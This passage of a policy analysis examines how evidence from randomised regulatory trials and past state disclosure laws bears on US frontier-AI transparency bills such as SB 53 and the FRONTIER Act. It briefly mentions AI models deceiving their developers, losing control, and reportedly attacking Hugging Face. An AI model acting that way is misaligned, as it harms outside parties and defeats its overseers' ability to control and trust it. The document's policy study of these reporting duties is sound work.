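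The wording of some documents is better evidence of a legal effect than the scores are. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework. According to Zhu, its promise to justify material updates within 30 days follows the law almost word for word, so the law very likely influenced it. The evidence about Google is weaker. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, matching a category in the EU code. Wan and colleagues treat this as a sign of the code's influence, but Google might have added it anyway.

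The EU's training-data summaries are the strongest evidence that a disclosure duty leads companies to publish. Companies are unlikely to have published dozens of documents matching an official template without a law requiring them, especially as training data was where they had been most secretive. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their data and gave outsiders no access to it. However, AIAL's grades suggest that many of the summaries contain little that a reader can use.

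It is less clear whether the duty itself or the threat of penalties made the difference. AIAL says that many additional companies had published summaries by the time enforcement began, but gives no earlier count. Wan and colleagues matched their training-data indicators to the EU template and expected the 2026 edition of the index to show an improvement. If scores rose on those indicators but changed little on matters that the Act leaves private, that would be much better evidence that the law had an effect than the gap between companies that signed the code and those that did not.

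## Randomised trials of rules in other fields

Companies could choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but in a controlled trial the organisers decide who comes under a new rule, ideally by lottery. Everyone else stays under the old rule as a control group. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody has measured. Any clear difference that later appears between them is probably due to the new rule.

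Governments have rarely tested regulations in randomised trials, but two such trials are well documented, one on the sale of shares in the United States and the other on pollution audits in India.

### Lifting a rule for one stock in three

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later for less. Many people blamed them for the crash of 1929, and in 1938 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restricted the practice. Traders could sell an exchange-listed stock short only above the price of the last trade, or at that price if the most recent price change had been a rise. This "tick test" was meant to stop short sellers from pushing a price down step by step. Many Nasdaq stocks came under a similar test in 1994.

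For decades, nobody settled whether the tick test worked. According to the SEC's 2007 staff study, *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO*, the agency proposed suspending the test in 1976 but withdrew the proposal in 1980, after the New York Stock Exchange and others warned of more volatile markets. A 1991 congressional report asserted that the test stabilised the market but cited no evidence.

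The agency then arranged the Regulation SHO trial, named after the regulation that authorised it. Under the order that set up the trial (SEC, 2004), officials started with the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, and removed stocks that had no price restriction and companies that had only just gone public. They sorted the rest by market, ranked them by the value of shares traded each day, and lifted the restriction for every third stock. The others became the control group.

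Anyone with the ranking could have predicted which stocks would be chosen, so this was not strictly a lottery. But whether a stock came second or third in its set of three had little to do with its prospects, and no company could volunteer or refuse. The staff also found that the two groups had traded similarly in the months before the trial.

The trial was due to start in January 2005, but trading firms needed time to change their systems, so the SEC postponed it to May. At the agency's request, nine exchanges and other market bodies published their short-sale records so that outside researchers could run their own analyses.

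### What the trial found

The staff compared 504 exchange-listed pilot stocks with 973 controls, and 439 Nasdaq pilot stocks with 917 controls, over the first six months. One of their methods was to estimate this equation for each trading day and average the results:

market quality = α + β₁ × pilot + β₂ × market quality before the pilot

"Market quality" stands for whichever outcome is being studied, such as volatility. "Pilot" equals 1 for a stock freed from the restriction and 0 for a control, so β₁ estimates the effect of lifting the rule. The last term accounts for pre-existing differences between stocks. Comparing the two groups largely cancels out the effect of a turbulent week on the stock market, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do.

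| Outcome | Effect of lifting the restriction |
|---|---|
| Volume of short sales | Rose |
| Short positions still open | No significant change |
| Number of shares on offer at the best quoted prices | Fell |
| Ease of trading overall | No clear change |
| Volatility within the day | Rose on some measures, mainly for smaller stocks |
| Volatility from day to day | No change on average, but lower for large stocks and higher for small ones |
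| Share prices | Listed pilot stocks did 0.24 percentage points worse than controls on the first day, but about the same over six months |

The staff also looked for "bear raids", in which short sellers drive a price down to frighten other investors into selling. A raid should cause a sharp fall that soon reverses. Sudden reversals over five-minute periods were more common in pilot stocks, but sharp rises reversed as often as sharp falls. The staff took this as a sign of extra volatility and found no evidence of raids.

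The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) repealed the price restriction on short sales for all stocks from July 2007, three years after the agency ordered a one-year trial. Most commenters supported repeal, but two exchanges raised objections worth considering when planning a pilot.

The American Stock Exchange, which listed many small companies, wanted more study of small stocks before the SEC lifted the rule for them too. The SEC replied that the evidence for keeping the rule on small stocks was too weak, and that it wanted one simple rule for the whole market. The trial had produced data on volatility, but the SEC's preference for simplicity was a policy judgement that could not have come from any trial.

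The New York Stock Exchange supported repeal but pointed out that the market had not fallen unusually fast or far during the trial, so nobody knew how unrestricted short selling would work in a crash. It asked the SEC to let exchanges propose restrictions for such an emergency. The SEC declined, though it kept the power to grant exemptions later. It tightened short-selling rules during the 2008 financial crisis, and in early 2010 it introduced automatic restrictions known as the "alternative uptick rule", according to the National Law Review's *Trading Halts and Other Trading Restrictions*.

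The exchange had correctly identified a question the trial could not answer, though this reversal doesn't prove that the old rule would have helped in 2008. A pilot of AI disclosure could have the same gap. If no serious incident happened during the pilot, officials would learn how developers report in normal conditions, but very little about how they report when one of their models has just attacked another company.

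The SEC's staff also warned that traders might act differently once the change was permanent, and that would-be manipulators might have been careful while they knew the agency was watching. AI developers in a pilot would have a similar reason to write unusually good reports.

### Reusing the same trial

Researchers went on using the pilot's published data for years, and the more tests they ran, the more statistically significant results they could expect by chance. The staff had already met this problem on a small scale. Of their 32 tests for price reversals over half-hour periods, one was significant at the 5% level. They dismissed it because 32 tests of a rule with no effect would produce one or two such results by chance.

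The same reasoning applies when many research teams reuse one trial. Suppose they test 100 outcomes that the price restriction never affected, from company investment to managers' pay. At the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to have changed, and those five are the most likely to reach a journal. A reader of any one article cannot tell how many other outcomes researchers tried. Later findings therefore need to meet a stricter threshold and, preferably, be confirmed in a separate trial. The SEC's own main results are less affected, because its 2004 order had already listed volatility and liquidity among the outcomes the agency would examine.

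Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020) raised the separate problem that traders could deal in both groups of stocks, while standard methods assume that the trial does not affect the control group. A fund betting against an industry, for example, might have sold more of the unrestricted stocks and fewer of the restricted ones. The trial would then have reduced short selling in the control group, and the gap between the groups would exaggerate the effect of removing the rule everywhere. Boehmer and colleagues argue that measuring this kind of effect, known as a spillover, requires a different statistical approach.

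### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The Indian trial is more relevant to AI disclosure because it tested how to get truthful reports about companies. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The rest kept the existing system.

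| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

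For most factories, the old fee was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not measuring the pollution at all.

To check the audits' accuracy, the researchers had the colleges remeasure pollution at a selection of factories in both groups near the end of the second year. In the control group, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, but auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, so some 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. A reading just below the limit satisfies the law without looking suspiciously good. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were in that range, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

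The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the new terms applied than at the others. The improvement therefore came from the terms and not simply from better auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and the dirtiest factories had made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the owners expected the regulator to see the true figures and act on them. The owners had good reason to expect this, since about one factory in ten had its water or electricity temporarily cut off in the year before the trial.

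### What Gujarat implies for AI reports

The trial established whether reports were true and whether anyone acted on them, which the audits of AI companies' documents had left open. An evaluator who only counted submissions would have wrongly concluded that the reform did nothing. Factories in the reformed group were no more likely than the controls to submit an audit in the first year (70%, against 74%), and their small lead in the second year could easily have been chance.

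Under SB 53, a developer tests its own model and writes its own report. In Gujarat, more than a quarter of the readings falsely showed compliance even though factories had to hire an outside auditor. A legislature therefore shouldn't assume that self-reports are accurate, or that hiring an auditor will make them so. The same caution applies to Illinois's audits from 2028. The Gujarat figure can't be used to estimate how many claims in system cards are false, because AI companies face different temptations and far more public attention.

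California's advisers have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. The trial supports that idea only as part of a package, because the researchers introduced assignment, central payment and spot checks together and could not measure the effect of each. They argue that each measure depends on the others, since an assigned auditor whom nobody checks could take a bribe, and one whose fee doesn't cover the work may still invent the numbers. Their evidence that accuracy bonuses had a separate benefit comes from changes between the first and second years, not from randomisation.

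Copying the spot checks would be harder. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. A second team could repeat a standard test on the same version of an AI model, but many dangerous abilities have no agreed test method, and the result can depend on how skilfully the testers draw the ability out. If two teams got different results, it might be unclear whether the developer had misreported its own.

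A regulator also has to be willing to act on what it learns. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its power, and owners knew that it sometimes did. California's maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so accurate reports might do less to change such a company's conduct, unless customers or the courts responded.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. The safest lesson for AI is that changing the terms on which auditors work can change what the same auditors report.

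### The power to run an experiment

A government also needs legal authority to apply a rule to some companies and not others. The SEC lost a case on this point in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. SEC* (2020), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The agency had wanted to study the fees that stock exchanges charge for trades and the rebates they pay to brokers who send them orders. Critics thought the rebates might harm investors. Courthouse News reported that the planned Transaction Fee Pilot would have placed 1,460 randomly selected stocks in two test groups. The pilot would have banned rebates in one group and cut the maximum fee from $0.0030 to $0.0010 in the other, according to FindKnowDo's *D.C. Circuit Vacates SEC Pilot Program for NMS Stocks*.

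The exchanges sued before the trial could begin, and won. Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the SEC's powers did not cover a "one-off" regulation issued "merely to secure information" that might reveal a problem worth regulating (quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Appeals Court Tosses SEC’s Maker-Taker Pilot*). The court objected that the SEC had identified no fault in the existing rules and proposed no remedy. It said the SEC had acted "solely to 'shock the market'" and collect data (quoted in Goodwin's *Big Win for Stock Exchanges as DC Circuit Court Grounds SEC Transaction*, 2020).

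This is awkward for anyone who favors piloting, because uncertainty about whether a rule is needed is often the best reason to run a trial. But the ruling may leave some room for such trials. Sherry (2020) reported in *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot* that one judge agreed with the result but wrote that the SEC can run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress. The judge thought the agency had to do more to explain why there was a problem and how the rule would help. Markets Media's *Transaction Fee Pilot Hits a Wall* (2020) suggests that uncertainty could justify a trial if the agency stated that the uncertainty was causing significant enough harm.

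The earlier short-selling trial was probably less open to challenge because the SEC was reviewing a particular rule of its own, had set out alternatives to it, and lifted a restriction, whereas the fee pilot would have imposed new ones. A pilot of AI disclosure would look more like the fee pilot, because it would impose new duties on only some developers. The ruling interpreted the SEC's powers, so another agency's statute might allow more. Even so, a federal agency that relied on general rulemaking powers would risk the same kind of lawsuit. Congress could avoid most of this risk by authorising the pilot in a statute that specifies the question, the groups and the end date.

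Section 1032(e) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau approve trials in which a company gives customers a new disclosure designed to improve on the official model form. During the trial, which must be limited in time and scope, the bureau can treat the company as complying with the normal disclosure rules or exempt it from them. A bank could, for example, test a clearer explanation of loan costs without risking a penalty for abandoning the standard wording.

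Like a sandbox, the waiver gives companies a reason to take part, but those that apply are volunteers, which creates the same selection bias as in the OECD's trials. An agency could reduce that problem by accepting more applicants than it needed and choosing at random which of them used the new form. The results would still apply only to the kind of company that volunteers.

A waiver also requires an existing duty to waive. Congress could not use waivers to test whether AI developers should have to publish anything, but it could pass a basic disclosure duty and let an agency test better versions of the required report. That would fit the argument for a law that can be revised.

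### What frontier AI lacks

The two completed trials worked under conditions that a trial of AI developers could not easily reproduce.

| Condition | Short-selling trial | Gujarat trial | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units to compare | 943 pilot stocks and 1,890 controls | 233 reformed factories and 240 controls | A small number of developers |
| How often outcomes appear | Continuously during trading hours | Three audit visits a year, each covering several pollutants | A few major releases a year per developer, with serious incidents less often |
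| Links between the groups | Traders could deal in both | Some auditors worked in both | Developers read and copy one another, and the same staff may write all of a company's reports |

Random assignment balances groups only on average, so the number of participants matters. In the factory trial, each group had more than 200 plants, mostly textile plants of modest size, so a few unusual ones made little difference. AI developers are few and very different from one another. Their scores in the transparency index were far apart, so random assignment could create a large gap between the groups before any rule took effect. The minimum number of developers would have to be calculated when designing a pilot.

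The SEC's staff could detect effects as small as a quarter of a percentage point within months because the outcomes they measured were frequent. A trial of AI disclosure would have to wait for new models to be released, and serious incidents might be too rare to compare.

Randomising models instead of companies would give the trial more units to compare. An agency could require a detailed report for some of a developer's models, chosen at random, and a basic one for the rest. The behaviour of the Gujarat auditors suggests that a firm can apply two standards at once when the incentives differ. But a team that has built a new safety test for one model will probably use it on the next, even if that model needs only a basic report. The control models would then improve too, and the trial would make a useful duty look ineffective.

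Random checks of individual claims avoid some of these difficulties. An official could randomly select claims from published transparency reports and have a second team verify them, much as the colleges remeasured a fifth of the auditors' readings. Even a few developers make many claims, so this could show how often claims in their reports are wrong. Finding out whether the duty to publish had made anyone safer would still require a comparison with developers or models not subject to it.

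## How local disclosure rules became national ones, or did not

Legislatures rarely wait for a randomised trial before they adopt a disclosure rule. New York City's requirement for calorie counts on menus and California's requirement for notices about stolen personal data both started locally and spread. Researchers measured the effects of both, so we can check whether other legislators acted before the results came out.

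### Calorie counts on menus

New York City's Board of Health first tried to require calorie counts in 2006, but only from restaurants that already gave customers calorie information voluntarily. This gave restaurants a reason to stop providing it. A federal judge struck the rule down in 2007 because federal law already governed voluntary nutrition claims. The city then wrote a rule for every chain with at least 15 outlets nationwide, and it took effect in spring 2008. A federal appeals court upheld that version in *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009).

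The largest early study found a small effect. In *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants*, Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen (2011) analysed more than 100 million Starbucks transactions and compared stores in New York with stores in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule. The average purchase in New York fell by 6%, from 247 calories to 232. Customers bought less food, or food with fewer calories, but hardly changed which drinks they bought. Starbucks lost no profit on average.

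Other researchers found no effect. In *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (2009), Elbel, Kersh and colleagues collected receipts from 1,156 adults at fast-food restaurants in low-income neighborhoods of New York and in Newark, New Jersey, which had no labels. About 28% of the New Yorkers who noticed the labels said the information had influenced their choice, but customers did not buy fewer calories than before. A study of that size could easily miss a 6% fall, so its result does not contradict the Starbucks finding, but it shows that asking people whether a disclosure influenced them is a poor way to measure its effect.

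A larger survey helps explain some of the disagreement. Dumanovsky and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 15,000 lunchtime customers of 11 New York fast-food chains before and after the rule. A simple comparison showed no overall change in calories per purchase. Calories fell at three chains, including McDonald's, but rose at Subway, which was promoting a cheap large sandwich at the time. About 15% of customers said they used the calorie information. They bought 106 fewer calories than the rest, though some of them were probably careful eaters already.

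Senators agreed on a national menu-labelling format before these results were published. Representative Rosa DeLauro had proposed a national law in 2003, before New York acted. Once several cities and states had passed their own rules, restaurant chains wanted a single format. In June 2009 senators with rival bills agreed on one, with the National Restaurant Association's support. Elbel and colleagues published their study four months later, and the Starbucks study came out as a working paper in January 2010. President Obama signed the requirement that March as part of the Affordable Care Act. Members of Congress could have read both studies before the final vote, but the main terms were already settled, and the two studies supported different conclusions.

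The federal law covers chains with 20 or more outlets and bars cities from imposing different requirements on them. The Food and Drug Administration did not finish the detailed rule until December 2014, and repeated postponements moved the compliance date to May 2018. In 2017 New York City tried to enforce similar requirements before that date, but it agreed to wait after trade groups sued and the federal government sided with them. A national law can therefore hold back local rules for years before its own duties apply.

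Later research suggests that New York's first year was a poor guide to the lasting effect. Petimar and colleagues (2019) studied 104 restaurants in one southern fast-food franchise that added calorie labels in 2017. The average order fell by 60 calories, or about 4%, but more than half of that reduction had disappeared a year later. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the change. Even so, a legislature that looked only at the first few weeks would have overestimated the lasting effect.

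### Notices about stolen data

California's breach notification law took effect in July 2003. A business or state agency that lost control of certain unencrypted records, such as names together with Social Security numbers, had to tell the affected Californians without unreasonable delay. The legislature passed the law after an intruder broke into a state payroll database with details of about 265,000 public employees, including legislators.

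A scandal in early 2005 led other states to adopt the idea. The data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had obtained personal records. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as California law required, and extended the notices to about 145,000 people nationwide after other states objected. About 20 states passed notification laws that year, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in 2018.

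The best-known estimate of the laws' effect came too late to influence most of these decisions. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. The laws' staggered start dates let the researchers use states without a law as a comparison. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

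theft rate = state effect + period effect + β × law in force + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Florida and Vermont. The period effect accounts for national changes, such as a new kind of fraud. The remaining term, β, is the estimated effect of the law. Romanosky and colleagues found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They cited an estimate that breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, which implies that identity theft overall fell by at most about 2%.

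The true effect may be larger, because a notice can prompt someone to check an account and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Companies also sent notices to people in states without a law, as ChoicePoint did, which made those states a weaker comparison. The estimate also depends on the period studied. In 2008 the same researchers presented an earlier version, using data to 2006, that found no statistically significant effect. More than 40 states had already passed a law by the time they presented it.

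Congress passed a breach notification duty for health data in 2009 but never a general one, although members introduced bills from 2003 onwards. Preemption was one of the main obstacles. In 2015, 47 state attorneys general urged Congress not to displace their laws with a national one. Companies dislike having to follow dozens of similar laws that differ on what counts as personal data, how quickly to send notices and whether a harmless breach requires one. A successful local rule can still reach everyone without a federal law, but in this case that took 15 years.

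### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Frontier AI has followed parts of both histories. The federal executive branch has tried to stop state laws before Congress decides what should replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

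The order does not void any state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to strike one down. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a related theory, implied preemption, which holds that federal law already displaces a state AI law wherever the two conflict, even though Congress has never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

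Pressure can influence a state without a court ruling. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a White House office told the state Senate's leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

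Either legislature might have done the same without the pressure. But if the pressure did matter, Congress is learning only from states that were willing and able to resist Washington. It will see what happened in California and New York, but not how a disclosure law would have worked in Utah.

### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its disclosure duties closely followed California's, including the deadlines for incident reports, which would go to CAISI. It went further than California by requiring large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers.

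The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The bar would have expired three years after enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The federal disclosure duties would not have expired with it, so from the fourth year states could again have added disclosure duties of their own.

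The case for this arrangement is that one company builds a model for the whole country, so there should be one set of rules for building it. States would keep their power to regulate how people use the model. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls that division logical but expects it to be hard to apply, because developers keep changing models after release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a state chatbot law that is aimed at the product the public uses but also regulates development, because it requires changes to a model's training.

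Opponents focused on what states would lose. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". On June 16, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption provision. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but worse than nothing as written because it displaced so much state law.

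The three-year limit looks like a learning period, a term that a similar proposal had used. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a statute that combined transparency duties with a "three-year national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The matching length may be a coincidence. Either way, Congress would learn less than the name suggests, because the state duties would be suspended for the whole period. When it had to decide whether to renew the bar on state laws, it would not know whether the federal duties had worked better than the state ones. The draft did include a pilot, in which federal officials would create a template for documenting AI models, but the pilot would test the template rather than the duty to disclose.

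### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than the June draft on several points, and most of the changes bring it closer to the laws of New York and Illinois.

| Term | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
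|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes a transparency report | California: all frontier developers, but only large ones report on risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | California: 15 days; New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Is loss of control reportable if nobody is hurt? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is deception of the developer reportable? | Yes, if it shows increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, on the same condition |
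| Register of developers | New York and Illinois: large developers file business details | None | Public list of large developers |
| Outside checks | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | Licensed verifier for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier as well for very large ones |
| Bar on state laws | None | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on three subjects, with no end date |

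The bill defines a large developer by both revenue and spending, whereas California uses only revenue. Over the previous three years, a company and its affiliates must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could therefore count as large. Very large developers must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

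The bill would require every frontier developer to cover its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results in its transparency report. However, it refers to assessments made under a developer's safety framework, and only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer could therefore comply by reporting that it had made no such assessment.

Two of the bill's provisions would give federal officials more information than California's officials get. A developer that redacts a public report would have to send the Commerce Department the full version, while California lets the developer keep it. A developer that gives partners early access under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could delay publishing its report until the wider release, but it would have to send the department the report by the time the partners got access. Officials could then read the report and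 question the company before the wider release, although the bill does not require them to.

The public register would give outside auditors an official list of companies, which California lacks. A researcher could look for the framework of each company on the federal list. The list would leave out smaller frontier developers, so it could not be used to check for every transparency report.

The 72 hours start when a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Lawyers could disagree about whether California's definition required OpenAI to report the July attack. The federal bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, without requiring injury. The attack would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

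### What Section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. "New" could mean duties that states create after the federal law passes, or any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports the broader reading, because it describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court would start from the bill's text and might not treat the summary as decisive.

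The bill would take away the states' power to write disclosure rules. Generally applicable laws would survive, so the California attorney general's case against OpenAI, which rests on such laws, could probably continue. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal disclosure duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines also leave a gap. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, but the federal framework duty would not apply to developers until March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to set up a channel for incident reports. Most companies would probably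 leave their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year nobody could penalise a company for breaking its framework.

The bill also includes few ways to learn from its disclosure duties. The department would send Congress a yearly summary of incidents from 2028, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the verifiers' independence. Neither would have to measure what disclosure cost or whether it changed developers' conduct. Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if a pattern of incidents showed that smaller models were dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

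### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. On December 1, Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

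The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the law firm considered the prospects of any AI law uncertain, with Democrats controlling Congress and a Republican in the White House.

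A federal floor requires someone to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report an incident but covers ten kinds of incident, while the federal law gives them three days and covers four. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it has to decide whether speed or coverage matters more. If it compares them term by term, developers may have to report the four federal kinds within three days and the other six within 15. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying a method in the law and naming an official to apply it.

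The choice between a floor and a ceiling also affects what later legislators can learn. Under a ceiling, Illinois could not run its own audits alongside the federal ones, so nobody would learn whether its audits caught more errors. A floor would allow that comparison, but states could test only stricter rules. No state could try a shorter report to see whether readers lost anything. A floor removes only the weaker rules, so companies might still face several stricter ones, as they have with breach notices.

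### State laws that accept federal compliance

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each include a way to reduce duplication with federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how it works. A state agency first decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirement. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule, and the state treats it as compliant as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates state law.

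In California and New York, these clauses cover only incident reports. Illinois extends them to safety frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster does not list transparency reports among the duties covered in any of the three states, but duplication is least burdensome for these reports because a company can satisfy several governments by publishing one document that includes everything they ask for.

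If California accepted a federal 72-hour deadline as an alternative to its own 15-day one, a company that opted for the federal deadline and reported on the seventh day would break California law, even though it would have met the state's own deadline. A cautious company might prefer to file twice. But if the federal law bound it anyway, it would already have to prepare the faster report, and opting in would save it a second filing.

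These clauses weaken the case for broad preemption because they let a company follow one rule while states keep the power to write their own. But they depend on the goodwill of state officials, who decide what counts as equivalent. A company that wants certainty across all 50 states would still prefer an act of Congress.

### Three positions in December

At the Washington panel on December 1, Fiefia, Matt Schruers and Butler all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about who should provide it. Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Keith reports that he said preemption "for its own sake" was not an objective and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. He warned that inconsistent rules could push smaller companies out of some states.

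His case is strongest where states want the same facts in different forms. If 20 states each defined a critical safety incident differently, a developer's lawyers would spend the first days after an incident reading statutes, and the public would gain little from the additional reports. His other examples fit frontier AI less well, since the conflicting age-verification rules he mentioned fall under different laws and few small businesses train frontier models. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

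Fiefia opposed broad preemption, saying of the limit in the June draft that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act as introduced would last even longer. His best argument is about speed. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, California had passed laws to add outside verification and was considering faster incident reports. A federal ceiling enacted in early 2026 would have blocked such changes until Congress acted again. But Fiefia would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those are the risks that frontier disclosure laws address. He plans to bring back his Utah bill, so he may see state law as a stopgap until Congress passes something adequate.

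Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. A strong federal law would then become the common standard without a special preemption clause, because courts already set aside state rules that directly conflict with federal ones. The advantage is that companies would get uniform rules only if Congress first gave the public a good law. But nobody yet knows which state's protections work best. Congress could easily identify the heaviest duties, but Illinois's audits have not begun, and no one has ever filed a report under New York's 72-hour rule.

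### What legislators copied

The idea of a national menu-labeling rule came from a debate Congress had already started, but city and state laws made it urgent. Congress changed New York's threshold and added details such as a statement of recommended daily calories. Senators had agreed on the terms before either study of New York's rule appeared, so the studies did not determine them. The local laws mattered chiefly because they led the restaurant industry to prefer one national rule to many local ones.

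States copied the basic design of California's breach notice law, and often its definitions, but changed the triggers and deadlines. They acted in response to the ChoicePoint scandal, without data showing that such laws worked. The first careful estimate found no significant effect, and evidence that the laws had reduced identity theft, at least modestly, came only after nearly every state had acted.

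The FRONTIER Act copies wording more closely than bills in either of the earlier national debates did. Its definition of deployment and its clause on models that deceive their developers follow California's SB 53 almost word for word. One provision requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be machine-readable, although the subsection describes no summaries. SB 53 does require summaries, so the phrase may be left over from text based on it. The 72-hour deadline and the register match the New York and Illinois laws, which had not taken effect when the sponsors introduced the bill.

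The sponsors had little evidence to draw on. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months, and the first official summary of incidents was not due until January 2027. Events seem to have influenced them more. Bullock dates a shift in the AI policy debate to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and the attack on Hugging Face became public in the week the sponsors introduced their bill. Like ChoicePoint, these events showed legislators that a problem existed, but not which disclosure duty would reduce it.

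## When results from a small trial hold at national scale

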